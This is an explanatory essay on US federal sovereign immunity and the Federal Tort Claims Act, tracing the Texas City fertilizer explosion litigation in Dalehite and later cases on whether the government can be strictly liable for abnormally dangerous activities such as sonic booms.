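# Sovereign Immunity and Strict Liability for Dangerous Government Programs

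## When can a person sue the United States for harm?

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Congress gives that consent for the United States by passing a statute, called a waiver. The most important waiver for people who have suffered injury or loss is the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946, which lets them sue the United States for certain torts committed by its employees. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award money, such as hitting a pedestrian while driving carelessly.

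The Act makes the federal government liable roughly as a private employer would be, with large exceptions. One exception is that the United States does not have to pay for harm from an unusually dangerous activity if it was careful, though a private company usually would.

Each US state has its own immunity rules, which cover the state and often its cities and counties. Federal rules matter most for a program that the national government runs.

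### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a construction company has to blast rock to cut a road through a hillside. It hires a licensed crew, uses the smallest charges that will break the rock, and checks the ground beforehand. The shock still cracks the foundation of the house next door.

Negligence is failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. The neighbor cannot point to any such failure here, so a negligence claim fails. Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whatever care the defendant took. Courts usually apply it to blasting, because blasting is an abnormally dangerous activity: it remains highly risky even when people do it with care. Under strict liability the neighbor has to prove that the blast cracked the foundation and what the repair will cost, and the company pays. (Older opinions use the terms "absolute liability" and "ultrahazardous activity" for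 the same ideas.)

If a federal road crew did the same blasting, the neighbor could have a claim under the FTCA only if the crew was careless, because the Supreme Court has read the Act to require fault.

### Private bills before 1946

Someone hurt by a company's employee can usually sue the company, because an employer is liable for what its employees do on the job. Sovereign immunity barred such suits when the employer was the United States. The victim could try suing the employee personally, but few employees could pay a large judgment. Contino and Kuersten (2023) explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* that the practical option was to persuade Congress to pass a private bill, a law that paid a particular person for a particular loss.

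In 1939 and 1940, Congress considered more than 1,700 private bills and enacted more than 300. Members complained about the time these bills took, and critics complained about favoritism, since a claimant's chances could depend on which member took up the case.

A general tort claims bill had been pending for more than two decades when an Army bomber flew into the Empire State Building in fog in 1945. Congress made the FTCA retroactive to cover the crash, applying it to claims arising on or after January 1, 1945. President Truman signed the Act on August 2, 1946, as one title of a larger law meant to make the legislative branch more efficient. Congress wanted to pay victims and to stop having to handle their petitions itself. It kept the power to pass private bills and has occasionally used it since for people the FTCA leaves out.

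### What the Act covers

Section 1346(b)(1) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, gives the federal district courts exclusive jurisdiction over claims against the United States for money damages for injury, death or loss of property. A federal employee must have caused the harm by a "negligent or wrongful act or omission" while acting within the scope of the job. The circumstances must also be ones in which a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the act or omission occurred.

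Most of these phrases exclude certain claims. A plaintiff who wants a court to stop a program, rather than award money for the damage it caused, needs another statute. Someone hurt by a contractor's staff generally has to sue the contractor, because the Act's definition of a federal agency excludes contractors. The Supreme Court has relied on the words "negligent or wrongful" to reject strict-liability claims.

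The Act creates no torts. It lifts immunity from claims that exist under state law, so the same accident can lead to payment in one state but not in another. It also gives no remedy for a constitutional violation by itself. If federal agents unlawfully search a person's house, that person must plead trespass or some other wrong that state law recognizes.

### The private-person test

Section 2674, in the U.S. Code's *Tort Claims Procedure* (2023), makes the United States liable "to the same extent as a private individual under like circumstances." This standard is easy to apply to a traffic accident but harder to apply when the government does something that private people do not do, as is the case with much of its dangerous work.

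The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Olson* (2005). Two workers injured in an Arizona mine, and the spouse of one of them, claimed that careless federal mine inspectors had helped cause the accident. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the suit proceed. It reasoned that mine inspection has no private counterpart, so a court could ask whether a state or city would be liable. Because Arizona would have held its own agencies liable, the Ninth Circuit concluded that the United States had waived its immunity.

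Justice Breyer, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected both steps. The statute refers to a private person, so a court may not substitute a city or a state. But "like circumstances" need not be identical, and the Ninth Circuit had stopped looking for a private comparison too soon. Breyer relied on *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which the plaintiffs alleged that the Coast Guard had failed to check and repair a lighthouse lamp. Private people do not run lighthouses, but they do sometimes undertake to warn others of danger. Under the Good Samaritan doctrine in ordinary tort law, they must do so carefully if others rely on them. The government accepted that private safety inspectors were a fair comparison for mine inspectors, and the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which Arizona doctrine applied.

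According to the Justice Department's reply brief in *United States v. Olson*, Arizona had made its own agencies liable for mandatory inspections, while a private inspector there owed a duty to third parties only if the Good Samaritan requirements were met. The injured miners therefore faced a harder standard once the United States was compared to a private inspector instead of a state agency.

Under this test, the government cannot escape liability merely because its activity has no private equivalent, but it does get the defenses a private person would have. When a man sued the Forest Service over careless road maintenance, the Ninth Circuit (2016) applied *Olson* and held the United States immune, because California protects private owners who open their land for recreation free of charge.

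### The exceptions

A claim that passes the private-person test can still fail under section 2680, which excludes more than a dozen categories of claim from the waiver. If the claim falls into any of these categories, the court has no jurisdiction and the case ends, however careless the employee was.

Some categories are narrow or historical, such as claims arising from the activities of the Panama Canal Company. Others could matter a great deal after a disaster:

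- The discretionary-function exception bars claims based on policy judgments by officials, even if the judgment was abused.
- The combatant-activities exception bars claims arising from combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war.
- The foreign-country exception bars claims arising in a foreign country.
- Another provision bars claims for damage caused by a federal quarantine.
- Another bars claims for damage caused by the Treasury's fiscal operations or by regulation of the monetary system.

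The intentional-tort exception, in section 2680(h), bars suits against the government for assault, false arrest, deceit and several other deliberate wrongs. In 1973 federal narcotics agents broke into the homes of two innocent families in Collinsville, Illinois, and held them at gunpoint. The agents admitted the mistake, but the families still could not successfully sue the government, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Martin v. United States*. After a public outcry, Congress amended the exception to let people sue over assault, false arrest and some other wrongs by federal law-enforcement officers.

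That amendment did less than some plaintiffs hoped. In 2025 the Supreme Court heard a case about another mistaken raid, this one by the FBI, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025). The Court let the family continue its suit but held unanimously that the 1970s amendment overrides only the intentional-tort exception, according to SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States*. Every other exception still applies to law-enforcement cases, and a plaintiff must overcome each one separately. In February 2026, the Court held five to four in *United States Postal Service v. Konan* that the exception for lost and misdelivered mail covers mail that postal employees deliberately refuse to deliver.

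Section 2680 does not list every exception. Courts have also barred suits by service members for injuries incident to their service, and some other federal statutes replace the FTCA with a separate benefits scheme.

### From claim to payment

If a Forest Service crew carelessly did the blasting that cracked the neighbor's foundation, the neighbor cannot go straight to court. Section 2675 requires the neighbor to file a claim with the responsible agency first, so that the agency has a chance to investigate and settle.

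Section 2401(b) of the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* title requires that a written claim reach the agency within two years after it accrues, normally on the date of injury. If the victim could not have known of the injury or its cause, as with some medical errors, courts count the two years from when the victim learns the basic facts. They may also extend the deadline for someone who pursued the claim diligently but faced an extraordinary obstacle.

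The claim must name a sum of money, and the court usually cannot award more than that. If the neighbor asks for $40,000 and the repairs turn out to cost $90,000, the court can award the larger amount only on new evidence that the neighbor could not reasonably have found earlier, or on proof of later events. This rule is riskiest for people with slowly developing illnesses, who must put a figure on harm that is not yet complete.

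The agency may pay, negotiate or refuse. Any settlement above $25,000 needs the Attorney General's written approval, unless the Attorney General has delegated that authority to the agency. Most claims end at this stage. For example, the Postal Service received about 15,000 tort claims in fiscal 1998 and paid about 11,000 of them. If the agency does not decide a claim within six months, the claimant may treat it as refused and sue. If the agency refuses in writing, the claimant has six months to sue, counted from the date the refusal was mailed. A claimant generally cannot sue first and present the claim to the agency afterward.

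A judge hears the case without a jury. Contino and Kuersten attribute this to a worry in Congress that jurors would find it hard to ignore the government's ability to pay. If the neighbor wins, state law generally determines how damages are measured, including any cap. The FTCA bars interest for the period before judgment and punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond the loss it caused. It also limits the lawyer's fee to 20 percent of a settlement with the agency and 25 percent of a judgment or a settlement reached after suit, and makes it a crime to take more. The fee limits probably discourage some suits that are expensive to prove, but they also leave more of the money with the victim.

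Awards can still be large. A federal appeals court upheld more than $100 million in damages for men who were falsely accused of murder and imprisoned because of FBI misconduct.

Successful claimants do not have to go back to Congress for their money, because Congress has set up a standing appropriation, the Judgment Fund, to pay judgments and settlements. Agencies pay settlements of $2,500 or less from their own budgets. In fiscal 2022 the Treasury recorded about $525 million in payments under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA).

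### Why the employee drops out of the case

The neighbor might prefer to sue the foreman who set the charges, but that has almost never worked since 1988. That year, the Supreme Court narrowed federal employees' immunity from personal tort suits in *Westfall v. Erwin*. Congress called the result "an immediate crisis" for the federal workforce and passed the law known as the Westfall Act.

Under the Act, the Attorney General certifies that the employee was acting within the scope of the job when the incident happened. The United States then replaces the employee as defendant. If the suit began in a state court, it moves to a federal one. All of the FTCA's conditions and exceptions then apply. If the suit is dismissed because the plaintiff did not first file a claim with the agency, the plaintiff can still file one, provided that the original suit was filed in time and the claim reaches the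 agency within 60 days of dismissal.

The plaintiff can dispute the certificate, and courts usually resolve the dispute under state employment law. In *Merlonghi v. United States* (2010), a federal export-enforcement agent driving home from work quarreled with a motorcyclist, showed a gun and swerved into him. The appeals court held that this had nothing to do with the agent's job, so the motorcyclist had no claim against the United States, but the agent lost the Act's protection. By contrast, an engineer who makes a terrible mistake while running a government experiment is still doing their job.

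The substitution helps many plaintiffs, since the Treasury can pay damages that the employee often cannot. But in *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the employee stays immune even when an exception to the FTCA bars recovery from the government. If the foreman's blasting decision falls under the discretionary-function exception, for example, the neighbor has no claim against either the United States or the foreman. One federal appeals court acknowledged that this leaves "certain tort victims without any remedy."

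That fits badly with the purpose Congress wrote into the 1988 law, which was to protect employees while giving injured people "an appropriate remedy against the United States." One reasonable defense of the rule is that public servants would do their work worse if each decision put their savings at risk, and that those savings would compensate hardly anyone after a large disaster. Victims of such a disaster lose mainly the chance to make the responsible individual answer in court. But for someone with a smaller loss, such as the neighbor, the foreman's insurance might have covered all of it.

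The Westfall Act still allows a person to sue a federal employee individually for violating the Constitution, or under a federal statute that separately authorizes suits against individuals. Ordinary carelessness with something dangerous usually doesn't support either kind of claim.

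## Why did the victims of the Texas City explosion lose in court?

In April 1947 two ships carrying government-made fertilizer exploded at Texas City, Texas, killing nearly 600 people. Survivors and relatives sued under the new FTCA and won at trial. They lost in the Supreme Court, which held that the discretionary-function exception covered the official decisions they were suing over. The Court was willing to assume that officials had been careless, because it read the exception to cover even careless decisions.

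### Munitions plants turned to fertilizer

After the Second World War, the United States had to help feed people in occupied Germany, Japan and Korea, where it feared unrest. It did not have enough food, or enough ships to carry it, so it decided to send fertilizer. Judge Rives wrote in *In Re Texas City Disaster Litigation* (1952) that ammonium sulfate would have been desirable, but no plants were available to make it. Idle munitions plants could readily switch to making ammonium nitrate, which manufacturers had long used in explosives.

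In *Dalehite et al. v. United States* (1953), Justice Stanley Reed traced the chain of command. In May 1946 the Under Secretary of War proposed using some 15 closed ordnance plants, and the Cabinet approved. The Army's Chief of Ordnance took charge and appointed a Field Director of Ammunition Plants to run the program. Private firms, including du Pont and Hercules Powder, operated the plants for their costs plus a fixed fee. They provided the workers and production experience, while the Army wrote detailed specifications and stationed personnel at each plant to apply them.

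Those specifications came largely from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that had made the same fertilizer since 1943. Workers coated the grains with petrolatum, rosin and paraffin to keep them from absorbing water and caking. They packed the product in 100-pound paper bags marked "Fertilizer (Ammonium Nitrate)."

The fertilizer changed hands several times before it reached the ships. The reopened plants could not meet the early demand, so the Army bought fertilizer from private producers and let them buy replacements later from government stock. One producer, Lion Oil, got its replacement fertilizer from three Army plants in Iowa and Nebraska and resold it through a broker to the French Supply Council, which represented the French government. The Army sent it by rail to Texas City, where the council had it stored in a warehouse for three weeks. Stevedores working for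 the French then loaded it onto the *Grandcamp*, which the French government owned, and the *High Flyer*, which was privately owned. The United States later argued that it had given up ownership and control well before the fire, but the trial judge disagreed.

### The explosions

Shortly after 8 a.m. on April 16, longshoremen saw smoke in one of the *Grandcamp*'s holds. According to the Coast Guard investigation quoted in *Grandcamp Ammonium Nitrate Explos./Fire, Texas City, TX* (Blanchard, 2023), the crew tried portable extinguishers, but the first officer forbade the use of water. The captain had the hatch closed, and the crew apparently fed steam into the hold. This was the normal way to smother a fire at sea, but ammonium nitrate supplies its own oxygen, so it keeps burning in a sealed space.

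At about 9:15 the 882 tons in that hold exploded and set off another 1,400 tons in a second hold. The blast killed all 27 Texas City firefighters who had responded, along with many people who had come to watch. The *High Flyer*, docked at a nearby pier with fertilizer and sulfur on board, also caught fire. Tugs failed to tow it out that night, and it exploded at about 1:10 a.m. on April 17.

Published figures for the death toll range from 468 confirmed dead to a guess of about 1,000, and Blanchard settles on 581 to 600. About 3,000 people were injured. The Coast Guard's investigators could not determine how the fire had started, though they noted that longshoremen routinely ignored the ban on smoking. When Hugh Stephens published *The Texas City Disaster, 1947* in 1997, the explosion was still the worst industrial disaster in American history by number of casualties. Stephens found that,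 apart from the victims' lawsuits, people quickly dropped the question of who was to blame.

### What the trial judge found

About 8,485 people filed 273 suits, according to the trial judge. When the litigation reached the Supreme Court, Reed counted some 300 claims totaling $200 million. The parties agreed to try one case in full and apply its outcome on liability to the rest. They chose the suit by the widow and son of Captain Henry Dalehite, who died in the disaster.

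After a trial of about 90 days, the judge accepted all of the 80 or more allegations of negligence and awarded the Dalehites $75,000. He named about 160 people as having contributed, in three groups:

- **Planners of the program.** They had learned enough to suspect that the fertilizer was dangerous, but stopped investigating before they knew all the facts.
- **People who made and shipped it.** They used a coating that made it more likely to burn or explode, packed it hot in paper bags that caught fire easily, and did not warn carriers or the city.
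- **The Coast Guard.** It failed to supervise the storage and loading of the fertilizer, and then fought the fire badly.

The judge concluded that the fertilizer "ought never to have been manufactured." The victims' lawyer made an equally broad claim, telling the court that everybody "from the President to dishwashers in the cafeteria" was at fault.

All six judges of the federal appeals court voted to reverse, but for different reasons. Judge Rives, writing for three of them, held that the exceptions in the Act protected nearly everything the officials had done. The other three believed that the United States could be liable for carrying out a discretionary plan carelessly. One of them, Judge Strum, saw no carelessness and blamed the ships' operators for packing the bags too tightly below deck. Chief Judge Hutcheson, joined by Judge Borah, wanted a new trial because he thought the victims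 could win if they proved that a prudent manufacturer would have given more warning.

### The Supreme Court's answer

The Supreme Court ruled against the victims by four votes to three on June 8, 1953, with two justices not taking part. Because the appeals judges had not agreed about the facts, Reed assumed the findings of negligence were correct and asked whether the Act allowed the claims.

The discretionary-function exception, in section 2680(a), applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused." Reed reasoned that an official cannot abuse discretion without being negligent or doing something else wrong, so an exception that covers abuse must also cover negligence.

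Hardly anyone disputed that exporting the fertilizer was a discretionary decision. The harder question was whether officials should have tested it further before shipping it in bulk. Reed answered that the government had made and shipped it for more than three years "without even minor accidents," so whether to test more was a matter of judgment for the people in charge. That description fits poorly with a boxcar fire he discussed later in the opinion. According to the dissent, the War Production Board had also hired an expert to study the explosion hazard, then ended the tests partway through, against the laboratory's recommendation.

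Every step in the manufacturing that the trial judge condemned had followed a written plan, which the Field Director's office drew up in June 1946. A typical example was the coating, which the judge thought did more than anything else to make the fertilizer dangerous. But ammonium nitrate cakes when wet and is then hard to spread on fields, so the program might have failed without some coating. Reed concluded that officials had weighed the needs of the program against what they knew of the risk, and that a court could not weigh them again.

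The labels mattered because they were the government's last act before the fertilizer passed into other hands. Reed found that the officer responsible had followed the Interstate Commerce Commission's regulations, which had no specific classification for the product except as fertilizer. At most, they required the words "oxidizing material," and they exempted bags under 200 pounds even from that. But the Coast Guard's investigators, whose findings Blanchard reproduces, determined that Army shipping officers at all three plants had violated those regulations by using an unauthorized shipping name. Reed did not discuss this finding. If the investigators were right, the officers had broken a rule, which is hard to describe as exercising judgment.

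The claims about the Coast Guard failed for two separate reasons. Reed wrote that making safety rules for a port resembles legislation, and that courts had traditionally refused to second-guess such decisions. He rejected the firefighting claim under the private-person test. Cities were not liable for their fire departments' mistakes, so he saw no ordinary liability to which the Coast Guard's could correspond. The Court abandoned this position on firefighting in 1957, in *Rayonier Inc. v. United States*, a case about a forest fire. In *Olson*, it later forbade comparing the United States to a city, as Reed had done.

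The Court also rejected the victims' fallback claim of strict liability.

### The bagging temperature

The dispute over bagging temperature shows most clearly how the exception affected an ordinary negligence claim. The Army's plan called for operators to begin emptying the kettles, where the fertilizer formed into grains, when the temperature reached 200°F. The trial judge found that bagging the fertilizer hot made it more likely to catch fire.

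In January 1947, three months before the disaster, the Bureau of Explosives of the Association of American Railroads wrote to the Army about a boxcar of the fertilizer that had burned, and suggested bagging at a lower temperature. The Field Director consulted the plants' commanding officers. The commanders of two of the three plants that produced the Texas City shipment replied that their plants loaded at about 200°F and advised against a change. Cooler bagging would have required either leaving each batch in the kettles longer or installing cooling equipment, and either option would have raised costs, cut output or both. Rives reported that the proposed temperature was 120°F and that the officers estimated it would have reduced production to less than half of what the program needed.

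One plant commander, Captain Hirsch, asked the Field Director's office to set a maximum loading temperature because heat was damaging the bags. The office replied that this was "a matter of process control" and did not belong in the specifications. Hirsch took the answer to mean that he did not need to consider what condition the fertilizer arrived in. The office called that a distortion but did not change the specifications.

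A private company that received the railroads' letter could also have decided that cooling cost too much, but if people then died, it would have had to persuade a court that the saving justified the risk. Reed held that courts have no power to find federal officials negligent for such a decision. Hirsch's correspondence makes this harder to accept, because the Field Director's office had itself declined to treat the loading temperature as a matter for the plan.

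The officers may nevertheless have been right about the temperature. Testimony at trial suggested that large masses of the fertilizer might ignite by themselves at around 300°F, and the government offered extensive evidence that the shipment had left the plants much cooler. An Army laboratory report, *Investigation of Sensitivity of Fertilizer Grade Ammonium Nitrate to Explosion* (1947), put the minimum temperature at about 302°F and called spontaneous ignition "highly improbable." The Army had an interest in that result, but its figure nearly matched the testimony. The claim about missing warnings was probably stronger, because it did not depend on how the fire began. Longshoremen who knew the cargo could explode might have smoked less around it, and the crowd on the dock might have stayed away.

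### Planning and operational decisions

Reed declined to say exactly where discretion ends. He held that it covers the decision to start a program as well as decisions by executives and administrators in "establishing plans, specifications or schedules of operations." His test was that "where there is room for policy judgment and decision there is discretion." The choices behind the Texas City shipment qualified because officials had made them "at a planning rather than operational level."

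This distinction would have meant little if victims could sue over the conduct of the people who carried out the plan. If a worker filled bags at 200°F because the specifications said so, making the United States pay for the worker's act would in effect make it pay for the officer's choice of 200°F. Reed therefore held that the acts of subordinates "in accordance with official directions" could not support a claim either.

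Some claims against the government were still possible. Everyone agreed that it was liable when a federal employee drove carelessly and hit someone. Reed also cited a lower-court case about a partly rotten tree that fell on a parked car at a government plant-research station. Deciding to keep the tree for research was discretionary, but the government would have been liable if its workers had cut the tree down carelessly. He cited another case in which a court dismissed a claim for damage from blasting in the Mississippi River because the Army's Chief of Engineers had drawn up detailed plans for the work. The Supreme Court has since stopped treating an official's rank as decisive.

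The Texas City victims had to prove that the employees were acting within the scope of their jobs, and the easiest way was to show that the employees had followed orders. Under the ruling, however, the same evidence helped place the claims within the exception. Rives noticed that the victims made virtually no claim that anyone had departed from the plan, and he suspected that the need to prove scope was the reason.

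### Jackson's dissent

Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in *Dalehite* with Justices Black and Frankfurter, began by arguing that the threat of damages gives people who run hazardous operations a reason to be careful, without the need for a criminal prosecution. Jackson thought the majority's approach would weaken that incentive for private manufacturers as well as the government. Federal lawyers were now arguing for lax standards of care whenever they defended an agency, and their arguments could lower the standards for manufacturers too.

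He pointed out that the residents of Texas City did not know what was in the bags, had no control over it and could not take shelter. Modern consumers are in much the same position, he argued, because they depend on products whose composition is complex and often secret. A buyer cannot test a drug to see whether it kills, and a railroad cannot experiment with the cargo it carries. He concluded that the producer must therefore do the investigating. A producer that knows or suspects its product might explode must find out what it has made and send warnings with it at each step of distribution.

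The government replied that it had been as careful as private manufacturers of similar fertilizer. Jackson answered that if industry practice set the standard, each new product would get "one free disaster" before the law required more care. He also did not accept that the danger was hard to suspect, because the fertilizer was made in former munitions plants under an explosives patent, with advice from companies that made explosives.

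Jackson relied on the failure to investigate, the manner of shipment and the lack of warning, so his argument did not require upholding every finding of the trial judge. He thought the government was careless because it resolved every conflict between safety and convenience in favor of convenience, even if no single lapse was negligent by itself.

Jackson agreed that nobody should be able to sue over the decision to send aid. But he saw no sign that any senior official had knowingly accepted the risk of an explosion, so holding the government liable would not make senior officials timid. If the Cabinet was deciding how hot the fertilizer could be when bagged, he thought a little more caution there would be healthy. He wrote that the majority's line changed the old maxim that the king can do no wrong to "The King can do only little wrongs," and he proposed a different one. The exception should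 protect officials when they govern by using powers that no private person has, such as making binding rules. When the government acts as a manufacturer, shipper or landowner, it should be liable for carelessness as others are.

### Which side had the better reading?

The majority had the better textual argument on two points. The exception covers any federal employee who performs a discretionary function, and it does not mention regulation. The phrase about abused discretion also shows that Congress expected some people harmed by negligent decisions to receive no compensation. Reed supported the first point with testimony from 1942, when an Assistant Attorney General told a House committee that the same principle covered action "not of a regulatory nature," including "the execution of a Federal project." This testimony is difficult to reconcile with the line Jackson drew.

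Both sides also relied on a paragraph that congressional committees had repeated in several reports. According to that paragraph, the exception would bar suits over an authorized activity, such as a flood-control project, "where no negligence on the part of any Government agent is shown." Reed stressed a second passage, which said the bill gave no remedy for discretionary acts "even though negligently performed." Jackson replied that the paragraph as a whole showed Congress was thinking of the discretion agencies use in regulating private people. Its examples of abused discretion do come from regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, while its example of a public works project involves no negligence.

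Jackson's case is stronger against the breadth of the majority's test. The statute does not mention planning or operations, and almost any decision about safety leaves some room for judgment. Rives had observed that the idea of negligence involves weighing a risk against the usefulness of taking it. If officials are immune whenever they do that weighing, an agency is liable for less the more thoroughly it plans a dangerous activity. Hutcheson's position in the appeals court avoided this result while still giving the exception some effect. He would have protected the decision to make and ship the fertilizer, but not a failure to warn people of its dangers.

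Jackson's deterrence argument is less certain than he made it sound. A company that pays damages loses its own money, whereas taxpayers pay for a judgment against an agency. The judgment might still embarrass the agency or draw the attention of Congress, but the pressure is less direct. His point about who could have prevented the harm would justify compensation even if officials never changed their behavior.

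### Would a private manufacturer have paid?

Jackson was sure that the Court would have held a private corporation liable on these facts. Later litigation casts some doubt on this. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court refused some of the victims permission to file a second petition for rehearing. Congress paid many of the victims through a relief act in 1955, and the United States took over their claims and pursued them against the French government and its shipping agent. The trial court in that case held that the captain's failure to stop smoking near the cargo had caused the fire.

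The appeals court reversed. Judge Rives (1961), in *Republic of France v. United States of America*, held that a reasonable person could have foreseen a fire but not the explosion, which had surprised even scientists. He agreed with the French that it would be "ironic" to hold them responsible for knowing what American officials had not known. He also quoted a passage in which Reed, going beyond the exception, had written that experience showed the fertilizer could be handled safely.

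Hutcheson dissented again, correctly pointing out that the victims had lost in 1953 because of the exception, not because the government had been careful. The ruling for France suggests that a private manufacturer might also have escaped liability by arguing that nobody could have expected the explosion. But a ship's captain who receives bags marked "Fertilizer" has less reason to investigate than the organization that made the contents in a munitions plant. Because the government was immune, no appeals court had to decide whether it should have known of the danger.

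## Can the government be strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity?

The government cannot be strictly liable under the FTCA for an abnormally dangerous activity. The Supreme Court has held that an activity is not "wrongful" within the meaning of the Act merely because it is dangerous. The Military Claims Act lets the armed services pay for some damage without proof of fault, but they decide those claims themselves.

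### The passage in *Dalehite*

As a fallback, the Texas City victims argued that the United States should pay simply because it had made and shipped something so dangerous. The trial judge had given them some support by calling the fertilizer a nuisance. Justice Reed rejected the argument in two paragraphs at the end of the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. He wrote that the Act requires a negligent act, so the government does not become liable by owning a dangerous commodity or engaging in an "extra-hazardous" activity.

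The victims pointed out that the Act also covers "wrongful" acts, and that the word must add something to "negligent." Reed agreed, but thought it added only a little, since a Senate hearing suggested that Congress had in mind trespasses that might not count as negligent. He also thought that if Congress had wanted strict liability, it would have borrowed from a law that already had it, such as the Suits in Admiralty Act, under which the government owes sick and injured seamen support and medical care regardless of fault.

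Major Fred Morrison, an Army lawyer, called this passage dicta in *Absolute Liability Under the Federal Tort Claims Act*, because he reasoned that the discretionary-function exception had already decided the case. Dicta are remarks that a court did not need for its decision and that do not bind later courts. Reed seems to have seen it differently, since he introduced strict liability as a theory he still had to dispose of.

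### Falling planes in South Carolina

Five months after *Dalehite*, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the Carolinas and nearby states, avoided applying the passage. Two government planes had crashed near an airfield in South Carolina. One exploded on Sandy Praylou's land, destroyed his barn and livestock, and seriously injured three of his children. The other exploded near a house where Edward Walker was working and injured him. A South Carolina statute made the owner of an aircraft "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground, whether or not the owner was negligent.

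In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Praylou* (1953), Chief Judge John Parker held that the United States had to pay for damage from a plane crash as any other aircraft owner would. He reasoned that South Carolina had made it a wrong to let a plane hurt people on the ground, so the crash was a "wrongful act" under the FTCA. He added that Congress had wanted to stop dealing with private bills and could hardly have meant to keep receiving them from plane crash victims.

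Parker thought it absurd for the government to pay when an employee crashes a truck into a house but not when he crashes an airplane into it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the government pays for the truck's damage only if the driver was careless, and it would pay for damage caused by a careless pilot too. His better point was that people usually can't establish why a plane crashed, so a rule that requires proof of carelessness will defeat many good claims.

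He distinguished *Dalehite* as a case about possessing dangerous property, whereas government employees had been operating these planes. But Reed had rejected liability for dangerous activities as well as for dangerous property. The Supreme Court nevertheless declined to review *Praylou*, and in 1957 it cited it with approval in a footnote in *Rayonier*, the forest fire case. Some scholars concluded that the Court had quietly abandoned Reed's view. Morrison found that courts outside the Fourth Circuit continued to follow Reed's view.

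### The boom over Nashville, North Carolina

On November 14, 1968, an Air Force plane on a training flight from California passed over Nashville, North Carolina, at three times the speed of sound and an altitude of at least 70,000 feet. A plane flying that fast produces a pressure wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. Jim Nick Nelms said that booms had damaged his house beyond repair, and he sued for $16,000. He could not afford a lawyer, so the appeals court asked George Allen to represent him. Allen later argued the case before the Supreme Court.

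In the Fourth Circuit's *Nelms v. Laird* (1971), Nelms could not show that anyone had planned or flown the mission carelessly. Judge Butzner followed *Praylou* and asked whether North Carolina would hold a private person strictly liable for a sonic boom. The state's courts imposed strict liability for blasting, but Butzner did not think a boom qualified merely because it resembled a blast. He applied the test in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, under which an activity was ultrahazardous if it was not in common use and carried a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate.

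Supersonic flight was plainly uncommon, and no amount of care could prevent the boom. To show that the risk was serious, Butzner cited the Air Force's own regulation, which required commanders to plan for the "maximum protection" of civilians and included a warning that damage might occur anyway. He sent the FTCA claim back for a trial only on whether booms had damaged the house and how badly.

That trial never took place because the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling 6–2 in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972). Chief Justice Burger, who joined the majority, had been an Assistant Attorney General in 1953, and his name was on the government's briefs in both *Dalehite* and *Praylou*. Justice Douglas, who had complained at the argument that booms were "a terrible nuisance" in the West, withdrew from the case before the decision.

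### Rehnquist's opinion and Stewart's dissent

Justice William Rehnquist began with the words of the Act. He wrote that *Dalehite* had not depended on whether Texas recognized strict liability, because Reed was interpreting a federal statute. The phrase "negligent or wrongful act or omission" therefore sets a uniform federal limit. Even where a state makes private people pay for harm without fault, the United States pays only if an employee did something negligent or otherwise wrongful, so on this reading *Praylou* was wrongly decided.

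Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Brennan, thought the phrase covered everything that state law treats as a tort. In 1942 the Senate had passed a bill limited to negligence, and a House committee added "wrongful" to reach acts that were "not necessarily negligent." The committees that recommended the final law in 1946 wrote that it would permit suit on "any tort claim" outside the listed exceptions, which do not include strict liability, although it was well established by then.

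Richard Stone, who argued the case for the government, gave a good answer, according to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court argument. The law imposes strict liability on activities that it permits and often values, so it is odd to call them wrongful. The structure of the Act also supports his position. The private-person test already requires liability under state law, so the word "wrongful" would add nothing if it meant only that.

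As evidence of what Congress intended, Rehnquist cited a memorandum for the House Judiciary Committee from 1942, when the discretionary-function exception first appeared in a draft. The memorandum contained an early version of the paragraph that both sides had relied on in *Dalehite*. It said the exception was meant to prevent suits in which no government agent had done anything wrong and the plaintiff's only argument was that the same conduct by a private person "would be tortious," which closely describes a strict-liability claim.

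Stewart objected that this history concerned only the discretionary-function exception, on which Rehnquist had said he was not relying. The objection has force, because Congress would have little reason to write an exception for claims that the Act did not cover anyway. But the memorandum also stated that courts would probably have rejected such suits even without the exception. The memorandum at least shows that someone advising the committee distinguished wrongful conduct from conduct for which a private person would have to pay.

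Reed had conceded that "wrongful" could include trespass, so Nelms could still argue that the government had trespassed. Rehnquist rejected this argument. A plane at high altitude does not itself trespass, because the Court had held in *United States v. Causby* (1946) that the air is a public highway. Judges in some early cases had treated the shock from blasting as a trespass, and a court might have treated the plane's pressure wave the same way. Rehnquist declined to do so, because modern courts, including North Carolina's, had stopped describing blasting damage as trespass and openly called it strict liability. He wrote that reviving the old label would "judicially admit at the back door" the strict liability that Congress had rejected.

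Stewart drew the opposite conclusion from the similarity between trespass and strict liability. He reasoned that if Congress meant to cover trespass, it probably meant to cover strict liability too, because blasting cases fit either theory. One justice had made a related point at oral argument, that someone who walks onto another person's land commits a trespass whatever they intend. Stone could only reply that a trespass without some element of fault might not be wrongful.

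A justice also asked whether sonic booms were close to intentional harm, since the Air Force knew that some would cause damage and flew anyway. Stone answered that a statistical certainty of some damage is typical of ultrahazardous activities and does not make the harm intentional. On this view, even if officials know that a program will eventually injure people, the victims cannot recover without showing that someone was at fault.

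Rehnquist's last argument was that Congress had studied the Texas City disaster at length before it paid the victims in 1955, and nobody had tried to change the Court's reading of the Act. Stewart noted that four justices had made the same argument from silence in *Indian Towing*, the lighthouse case, and had lost. He thought *Indian Towing* and *Rayonier* had replaced the grudging approach of *Dalehite*. Silence was weak evidence in 1972, because anyone who believed the Court had abandoned the rule had no reason to ask Congress to repeal it. It is better evidence now, because Congress has amended the FTCA in important ways since *Nelms* without changing the language the Court interpreted.

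### Would strict liability make judges review policy?

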